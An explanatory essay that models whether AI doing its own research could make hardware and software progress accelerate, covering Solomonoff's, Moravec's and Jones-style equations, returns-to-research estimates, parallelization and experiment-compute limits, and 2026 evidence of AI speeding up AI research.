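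A large error in forecast computing power can produce only a modest error in the forecast date. A goal 12 doublings away takes 24 years if each doubling takes two years, and 30 years if each takes 2.5. The effect is smaller when hardware is one of several trends. In Cotra's model, spending, hardware and algorithms together raise effective compute at a continuous rate of about 0.9 a year before the limit on spending applies. Shortening the hardware doubling time from 2.5 years to two would add 0.07 to that rate, which would bring a date 30 years away forward by only about two years.

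Cotra's error on algorithms was far larger. The difference between growth of 30% and 200% a year (d = 0.84) compounds to a 65-fold error in five years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

Forecasters can limit this kind of error by regularly remeasuring the starting level and the growth rate. If they do this every five years, an error of 0.07 a year never grows beyond a factor of 1.4 before the next correction. They can also give a range of rates, as Hobbhahn suggested, so that the range of outcomes widens with the horizon, as it should.

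### When the process itself changes

A range of rates is useful only if the same process keeps producing the trend. Suppose an economist in Hanson's model has measured growth of 4.3% a year for decades and is confident that the true rate lies between 3.8% and 4.8%. Over the next ten years, that range implies output will grow 1.46-fold to 1.62-fold. If machines replace labour at the start of the decade, output grows 90-fold instead. The economist measured the old rate correctly, and a longer record would only have narrowed the range.

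Errors from a change of process can also appear later than errors in the rate. A small error in the rate shows up gradually from the first year, which gives forecasters time to notice it. A forecast that hardware doubles every two years could be exactly right for 20 years and go wrong only when AI joins the research. If hardware then doubled every year, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 5.7 five years later. Hardware progress could instead slow down if research budgets levelled off.

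A forecaster could try to cover all of these cases with a very wide range around the old rate, but past data would not show how wide to make it. The alternative is to model what produces the rate. Hanson tried this with learning curves in a variation of the model, where technology improves with cumulative output and computer prices fall with the total number of computers ever built. With suitable values, this version reproduces the same history as the original, with output doubling every 16 years and computer prices halving every two.

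The two versions give very different growth rates once computers take over a little more of the work. Moving 0.009 of the exponent from human labour to computers shortens the doubling time of output from 16 years to 14 if the technology trends are fixed, but to 13 months with learning curves. Moving another 0.001 leaves the learning version with no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

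This extreme sensitivity arises partly because the chosen values start the economy very close to the threshold, so the 13 months should not be taken as a forecast.

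## The argument that the trend speeds up when machines do the research

Hanson's learning curves tie the hardware trend to production, while an older argument ties it to research. If researchers set the pace at which chips improve, and AI running on those chips takes over their work, then each improvement in chips speeds up the research behind the next one, and the trend should accelerate.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a cleverer successor, and says either could happen without the other. The speed explosion is easier to put into equations because the machines only have to become faster or more numerous, which can be modeled without a measure of intelligence.

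### The premises and where they could fail

The argument needs four premises:

- Research produces the hardware trend, and a given amount of research always improves chips by the same percentage. Critics can answer that part of the progress comes from production experience, or that each doubling takes more research than the one before.
- AI can do this research. But AI might do only some of it, such as design work but not experiments in a factory, and the tasks left to people would then hold back the rest.
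- Better chips supply more research, either because a budget buys more AI researchers or because each one thinks faster. Twice as many researchers may achieve less than twice as much, though, if they duplicate each other's work.
- Nothing else limits the pace. Factories cost a great deal and take years to build. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, also reports Hamacher's objection that models of this kind ignore coordination problems, competition and the allocation of resources.

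If all four hold, each doubling takes less time than the last. If factories or money do limit the pace, the trend can still accelerate until it reaches that limit.

### Solomonoff's equations

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from a time when machines can already do a computer scientist's work. Training the first such machine is expensive, but copying what it has learned to another is cheap, so the number of artificial researchers depends mainly on the price of hardware.

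Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The model is then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, each dollar buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when only people did the research, so the constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once machines have doubled the number of researchers, the cost halves every two years.

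The second equation can also be written dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying by R and replacing Rx with dc/dt gives R × dx/dt = Ac × dc/dt. Adding up both sides from the start gives R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2, and therefore

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the time until that date as 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Integrating the equation gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices offset much of the cut.

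Solomonoff's own forecast used R = 0.1. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's community of computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would add the equivalent of a tenth of that community in the first year.

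The table compares this forecast with one in which the same money buys AI researchers but computing per dollar keeps doubling every four years, regardless of their research.

| Years from start | Researchers, fixed trend | Researchers, responsive trend | Computing per dollar, fixed trend | Computing per dollar, responsive trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
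| 8 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 12 | 5.7 | 116 |
| 10.9 | 4.2 | 118 | 6.6 | 12,000 |

After five years, the two forecasts still give almost the same number of researchers. Most of the difference appears in the last year or two, when the equations are also least reliable.

Solomonoff did not expect an infinite community. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, a level the responsive forecast reaches about six weeks before the end. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Costs had fallen this way only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies. He could see several more on the way, but for those not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

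The second equation also sets β, the measure of diminishing returns, to zero and the parallelization penalty λ to 1. Each researcher therefore adds the same percentage to computing per dollar, however advanced chips already are and however many colleagues the researcher has. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that even this was too pessimistic for large machines. Human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of language, while the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other's work, so a machine n times as large might do far more than n times as much science. He gave no evidence for this, and he conceded in the same afterthought that his estimate of hardware costs might be 3 to 10 times too low.

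### Intel's engineers with older and newer computers

Chip designers have used computers for decades, so one might expect the loop to be running already. In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggests testing this by changing the computers and asking how much the pace of progress changes.

Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, the doubling time would lengthen from 18 months to perhaps 19. If they instead received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could use the extra speed but learn nothing from the design, he guessed it would shorten to perhaps 17. Intel probably spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories, so computing power was unlikely to be what held its engineers back. Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

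A reader called GenericThinker commented that designers have to simulate a modern chip before making it, and could not do so on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together. Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in process engineering, developing manufacturing methods, disagreed with Yudkowsky in more detail. He thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. He explained that the slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and that engineers find them through physical simulations whose quality depends on the computers available. He considered linking many slower machines a poor substitute, because few people could write software that used them well.

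When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed said that computers from ten years ahead might make each round of chip design hundreds of times faster. Jed assumed no gain in shrinking transistors, because that required many physical experiments that faster computers would not shorten. Intel would therefore have produced more designs, and more radical ones, with the same number of transistors.

One person's rough estimate is weak evidence, but the distinction between chip design and manufacturing matters more now than it did in 2008. Nvidia credits much more of its recent progress to design than to better manufacturing. A speed-up confined to design would therefore do little for Moore's Law in the strict sense, but it could substantially increase computing per dollar.

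Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Faster computers had been necessary just to keep up. This suggests that progress can depend heavily on computers without accelerating, because the growing complexity of the task can offset the extra speed.

Another reader, Tim Tyler, thought the feedback runs through the whole economy, because Intel's chips also help the people who write Intel's software tools and design its other equipment. On this view, the test would miss most of the feedback by giving better computers to only one company.

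### Engineers who run on their own chips

In Yudkowsky's second case, the engineers, their customers and their investors are all uploads, meaning software copies of human brains, and they run on the chips the engineers make. The robots that serve as their hands and eyes improve at the same pace as the chips. When chips double in speed, everyone in the economy thinks and works twice as fast.

The argument depends on distinguishing calendar time from subjective time, the time a researcher experiences. An uploaded researcher running at ten times human speed does ten subjective years of work in one calendar year. Moore's Law could be exponential in either kind of time. Human brains run at a constant speed, so a calendar year has always contained one subjective year for human researchers. The data on chips therefore fit both versions equally well, and would still do so after fifty more years of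 human research.

We can still choose between them by asking what causes progress. Yudkowsky points out that chip speed has risen exponentially with the number of times Mars has orbited the Sun, but nobody thinks the orbits cause the increase.

Let t be calendar time, y subjective time and s the speed of computers, in units that remove the constants. The historical trend is s = e^t. If subjective time is the real cause, the rule is s = e^y, and for people y = t. For uploads, subjective time passes at the speed of the computers, so

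dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at date C. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the same process in steps. Speed doubles after 18 months, then after another 9, then after another 4.5, and so on, becoming infinite after 36 months. In the differential equation this takes 26 months, because researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling. Ord proves that speed can become infinite only if the time each round of improvement takes falls towards zero.

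The test that had little effect on Yudkowsky's imagined Intel has a large effect on the uploads. If they receive chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge of how to make them, their progress per calendar year becomes 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky also imagines that chip technology in the human world would have stagnated for ten years after 2020. For uploads that ran at human speed in 2008 and doubled in speed every 18 months until 2020, those ten subjective years would pass in two calendar weeks.

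Yudkowsky said that none of this would really happen. The case works because it assumes that factories, robots and investors all speed up along with the engineers, which removes every other limit. If AI did the research but construction crews and chemical processes kept their ordinary speed, the construction and chemical processing would soon take up most of the calendar time.

Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models usually include. He also thought the post used "recursion" in two senses. One was accelerating growth, and he considered it an open question whether uploads designing chips would be an example. The other was a loop in which each factor encourages the next, but many such loops don't accelerate, so this one might not. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback could die out. If chip speed rose only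 with the logarithm of subjective time, for instance, running the researchers on the chips they designed would not produce explosive growth.

Another commenter wondered how much of Moore's Law came from hiring ever more researchers. Bloom and colleagues later measured an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers. This is a serious problem for s = e^y, which implies that so many extra hours of research should have shortened the doubling time.

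### How much feedback an infinite date requires

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still lead to an infinite point. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is an ordinary hardware trend. If computers alone do the research, dW/dt = V and speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec considered a mixture the most realistic:

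dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

In this solution, time t is negative and computer speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years. Ten years before t = 0, computers are only 3% faster than on the human-only trend. They are 21% faster five years before and twice as fast two years before, which is when machines first contribute as much to research as people do. A forecaster who compared the first few decades with a plain exponential would find almost no difference.

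Moravec admitted that V = e^W, where V is computing speed and W is knowledge, was too optimistic. It fits independent innovations, such as a sorting algorithm that halves the work and a circuit technique that doubles the number of components in a given space, because their benefits multiply. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker relationships between knowledge and speed. With V = e^√W, speed still became infinite. Growth was an ordinary exponential only when speed was proportional to knowledge, V = W.

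Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses the equation dA/dt = kA^p, in which A reaches infinity in finite time even when p is barely above 1, though that time can be very long. If a technology starts out growing at a continuous rate of 35% a year and p = 1.01, it reaches infinity after 286 years. After ten years it is only about 6% ahead of an exponential. Whether an equation reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast a takeoff would be.

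The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the type of equation that Ord later used to show that superexponential growth need not become infinite. In a discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, which Sandberg describes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify a power above 1 and suggested

dA/dt = kA log A

His example was the internet. When the number of users doubles, the internet serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Under this equation, the growth rate of A is k log A, which itself grows exponentially, so A grows double-exponentially. If k is 7% a year, a growth rate of 35% becomes 70% after about ten years and 140% after twenty.

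Ord gives a reading of the equation that is closer to AI research. He takes A to be the number of AI researchers and assumes that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they benefit a little from each other's discoveries. But he thinks duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of the narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic.

Kurzweil also rejected faster growth because infinite information seemed impossible. Sandberg thinks an impossible endpoint is a poor reason to reject an equation. Physicists still use theories of gravity that contain infinities. Sandberg adds that economists often choose equations that rule out explosive growth from the start. An exponential forecast from such a model is therefore partly a result of that choice.

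An earlier model of Kurzweil's has a related weakness. In Sandberg's version of it, knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the resources available for computing, and those resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, so knowledge again grows double-exponentially. Sandberg asks why the resources should grow independently of knowledge, when more knowledge would presumably enrich the economy that pays for them. If they respond to knowledge even slightly, knowledge again becomes infinite at a finite date, which Kurzweil's model avoids only by holding the growth rate of resources constant.

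### Whether the old rate can survive

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil about a chart that continued Moore's Law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve just as quickly as the machines became better at improving them. This would preserve the old rate, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why the difficulty and the machines' ability should grow at the same pace.

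Yudkowsky compares the mistake to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had measured a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. The measured trade-off had depended on the earlier policy. Similarly, a doubling time measured while people do all the research may depend on who does it.

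Hanson, by contrast, generally recommends relying on concepts that have already proved useful where data are plentiful, because it is far too easy to invent new ones for situations nobody has seen. The "difficulty" of the next chip and the "knowledge" needed to build it are harder to measure than transistor counts, so a modeller can choose curves for them that produce almost any forecast.

Yudkowsky replies with the extreme case of minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that their next generation of chips would still take exactly 18 months, but it could take a year if most of the work consisted of building and testing equipment. The example strongly suggests that the rate would change but gives little indication of how much.

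He also argues that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress in the past. This would be persuasive if research effort had been constant, but it grew, and that growth could have kept the trend exponential even as each doubling became harder.

Omitted factors can also bias these models in either direction. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's growth model was bound to underestimate acceleration because it counted only additional minds, not faster or better ones. Hanson answered that a modeller usually cannot avoid leaving out important factors. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the equations for uploads and for Solomonoff's growing community are bound to overestimate acceleration, because they leave out factories, materials and the rising difficulty of research.

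A forecaster who keeps the old doubling time after AI takes over chip research therefore needs a specific reason, such as a bottleneck that AI does not affect or a rise in difficulty that cancels the extra research. The long historical trend does not provide one, because people did the research throughout. But the trend could speed up without becoming explosive. Suppose each two-year doubling takes one year of thinking and one year of construction and testing. Researchers who think ten times as fast would shorten the doubling time to 1.1 years, and researchers who think a million times as fast would shorten it only to one year. Hardware growth would then rise from 41% to 100% a year and stay there.

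## Whether faster research outruns rising difficulty

Solomonoff's model left out diminishing returns, which Bloom and colleagues measured in chip research. With diminishing returns, if AI takes over the research, the supply of AI researchers has to grow faster than the difficulty of the work, or progress will slow again. Economists already have an equation that relates the two.

### The research equation

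The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, and modellers of AI takeoff have since adopted it. With L for research labour, the version in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as the computing that a dollar buys or the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is its increase per year.
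- L is the number of researchers working at once.
- λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much.
- β measures diminishing returns. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year, as Solomonoff assumed. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.
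- δ is a constant that depends on the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). Bloom and colleagues fitted the same equation to chips, with λ set to 1.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. It stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

The technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research. If r is 5 and the number of researchers grows by 7.4% a year, the technology's growth rate settles at 37% a year.

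### The threshold when AI does the research

Now suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C a fixed stock of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L becomes CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now δC^λ A^(λ − β), which rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r < 1, growth slows even though AI does all the work.

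Suppose software improves by 1%. Keeping up the old pace then takes about 1/r% more researchers, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. But the improvement also supplies 1% more researchers. If r is 2, half of the new researchers offset the added difficulty, and the other half speed up progress. If r is 0.5, the improvement supplies only half of the researchers needed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns can prevent an intelligence explosion even if a machine is able to design better machines. I. J. Good had thought such a machine would "unquestionably" set one off. An explosion is still possible when difficulty rises (β above 0), because progress accelerates as long as β is below λ.

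Values of r are comparable only between authors who define it as λ/β. Ord uses the same letter for a different exponent.

### One past, three futures

Suppose a technology has been growing at a continuous rate of 0.37 a year, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips. For hardware, A is computing per dollar and C is a fixed yearly budget for running AI researchers, but the algebra is the same. The table compares three forecasts, each starting from a level of 1.

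| Years from now | Old trend continues | Number of researchers stays fixed | AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 110 |
| 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | infinite |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.8 | – |
| 10 | 40 | 16 | – |

If the number of researchers keeps growing by 7.4% a year, the technology improves 40-fold (e^3.7) in ten years. If the number of researchers stays constant, it improves 16-fold, or (1 + 0.074 × 10)^5. If AI takes over the research with the same capacity as people have today, growth starts at the old rate and accelerates until the model breaks down after about 3.4 years, or 1/(0.8 × 0.37).

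All three forecasts use the same equation, constants and starting rate, so they fit the past equally well. They differ only in what happens to L from now on.

Historical data also leave λ uncertain. Under steady growth, dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of the workforce gives r, which equals λ/β, but many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio. For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 still give r = 5 and fit the historical record equally well, but AI research would then take 6.8 years to reach the infinite point, twice as long as before. So λ affects how soon progress accelerates, even though r determines whether it does.

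### Estimates for AI software

Most recent estimates of r are for software, because developers can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, without building a factory. The usual method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published an early study in this line of research in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite it and a later study from Forethought as evidence that β is above 0 for software too, which would mean that software progress slows down if the number of human researchers stays fixed.

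Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) then asked whether r is above 1. Besides the image-recognition study that Cotra had used, it collected measurements of how quickly the computing needed for a given result had fallen:

- For translation, efficiency doubled every four to six months.
- For training language models, it doubled every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14.
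- The cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, though part of this came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

Forethought estimated a doubling time of about six months from the two figures for language models. At that rate, r is above 1 unless the number of researchers doubles at least as fast. Forethought judged that the number of researchers had probably grown more slowly, so r was probably above 1. But most algorithms don't improve this quickly. In a survey of many kinds of algorithm, close to half had seen almost no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades.

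Ho and Parker Whitfill produced more formal estimates in 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central values of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers in a subfield by counting the different authors who had published in it. If ideas also came from a neighbouring field that was growing faster, this count understates the growth of research labour and makes their estimate of r too high. A slower-growing neighbouring field would have the opposite effect.

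Computing power is a more serious problem, because it grew rapidly over the same period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. If researchers credit such gains to research alone, their estimate will be too high for a period in which computing power stays fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents, and this makes r look too low.

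### A tenfold speed-up in about 17 months

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate under full automation. They averaged the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and then proceeded as follows:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies it by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the one before.
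3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. For simplicity, they rounded this up to nine.
4. At the current pace, software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts from today's pace of research, which may be too slow. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its current chips. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. That increase would speed up research immediately, before any feedback.

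The average λ of 1.40 shifts the result in the opposite direction. Taken literally, it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Tadepalli and most economists who worry about duplicated work assume that λ is at most 1. If we keep r at 1.39 but lower λ to 1, β becomes 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With λ at 0.5, it takes 44 months. Progress still accelerates, but the date of the tenfold speed-up moves by more than two years.

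Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, solved the same equation exactly. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite point comes after 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the infinite point comes sooner, after 16.65 months, because growth speeds up even during the first doubling.

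Li and colleagues also replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a range of dates for the infinite point instead of a single date. Even if a forecaster knew every parameter exactly, their percentage uncertainty about the time left would stay the same as the infinite point approached.

### Whether r stays constant

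All of these calculations hold r fixed while the technology improves many thousandfold. This is similar to assuming a fixed doubling time, except that r helps determine how the doubling time changes. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

A temporary acceleration can still be very large, as a made-up example shows. Suppose λ is 1 and β starts at 0.72, but β rises by 0.02 with every doubling of software efficiency. Then r falls to 1 after 14 doublings. Progress peaks at about four times its starting pace and then slows, so it never speeds up tenfold or becomes infinitely fast. Yet if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all 14 take only about 29 months. Software improves 16,000-fold in that time, compared with about 80-fold at the starting pace.

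The estimates are also based on human researchers, whose numbers grew far more slowly than the number of AI researchers might. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations of this kind against growth rates of a few percent a year. Replacing L with CA also assumes that doubling software efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. This is reasonable when better software lets the same chips run more copies of the same AI. But the estimates of r use training efficiency, which mainly lets developers build a more capable AI with the same chips, and nobody has established how many extra researchers a more capable AI is equivalent to.

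If a very large number of mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant researcher, counting researchers undervalues gains in capability, and the true r could be higher. The human estimates may therefore be wrong in either direction.

### How many researchers can work at once

If λ is constant, even at a value well below 1, adding enough researchers can make progress in the model arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, try them and build on the results, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

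Trammell therefore proposes that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit can rise as people or AI systems invent better ways to divide research. For example, a good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes in parallel. The AI company Anthropic has developed teams of AI agents that coordinate their work, which lets one project use more computing power.

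What matters is how quickly the ceiling rises. In the worked example with β = 0.2, suppose that the ceiling limits research from the start:

- If it rises in proportion to A, as fast as the number of AI researchers, the infinite point still comes after 3.4 years.
- If it rises only with the square root of A, the infinite point comes after 9 years.
- If it rises with A^0.2, it just offsets the rising difficulty, and the technology keeps growing at 37% a year.

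These match Trammell's three cases, in which the explosion goes ahead as usual, goes ahead more slowly or gives way to ordinary exponential growth. We can't tell from historical data which case applies. Trammell thinks there have usually been too few researchers to reach the ceiling, so the data contain little information about it. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed computing power, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

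AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

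In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam looks at experiments with groups of AI agents. He concludes that adding agents helps them solve many problems sooner but does much less to help them solve harder ones, and that the gains sometimes stop altogether. If AI research depends on conceptual breakthroughs, his conclusion is a strong reason to doubt forecasts based on millions of AI copies. But the experiments used today's models and methods of coordination, and Trammell argues that both can improve.

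Trammell suggests a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much the maximum progress changes.

### Experiments that need computing power

AI systems doing research also need to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same kind of chips as the systems themselves. The equation with L = CA leaves out these tests. A fixed supply of computing power does little to slow research if more careful thinking can easily replace experiments, but otherwise extra researchers will spend their time waiting for results.

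The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a new training method is worth testing only at 1% of the scale of the best current model. Software that is twice as efficient halves the computing power needed for a given experiment. But developers also use that software to train a model equivalent to one trained with twice the computing power, so an experiment at 1% of the new model's scale has to be twice as large. The two effects cancel, and developers can run no more experiments than before.

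Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected in 2025, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. Forethought was more optimistic because software improvements have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. This holds for an experiment of fixed size, but it doesn't help if the required size keeps rising.

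Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to make better predictions. But small experiments may miss effects that appear only at large scale, as with the transformer. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how well small experiments can predict large-scale results. The answer matters a great deal for r, because the historical estimates of r come from years in which companies could afford ever larger experiments.

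Data could similarly limit research. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers instead of on internet text. This suits AI research better than biology, because an agent can quickly test whether a change made training more efficient, while biology depends on slow and expensive laboratory work.

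### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under the usual equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and lets better technology help in two ways. It can raise efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks that AI can do, and it can raise capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do.

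Each has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When A rises by 1%, research per unit of computing power rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal the usual r.

If computing power is fixed, an explosion requires both numbers to be above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks left to people hold back the whole process. If only capability improves quickly, AI takes on more tasks but has less computing power for each.

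Tadepalli estimated capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate for efficiency returns was only 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from each input's uncertainty distribution, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and its rate of progress mattered more to the outcome than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ tenfold. This model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments would further lower the odds of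 an explosion.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI does only part of AI research so far, so Cunningham and colleagues asked how much today's improvements in AI speed up the research behind the next ones. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. That is 60% of the required gain, though they add that the actual gain has been rising.

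Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and concludes that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam links this estimate to the same model, so the difference from the 9% figure probably comes mostly from the inputs. Part of Naam's case rests on data from OpenAI, where the amount of text that AI models processed per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The amount of text processed is a poor measure of research output, but the number of experiments is also imperfect, since it depends on the supply of chips and leaves out progress from choosing better experiments.

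Naam also argued in September 2026 that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence against this six weeks later. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

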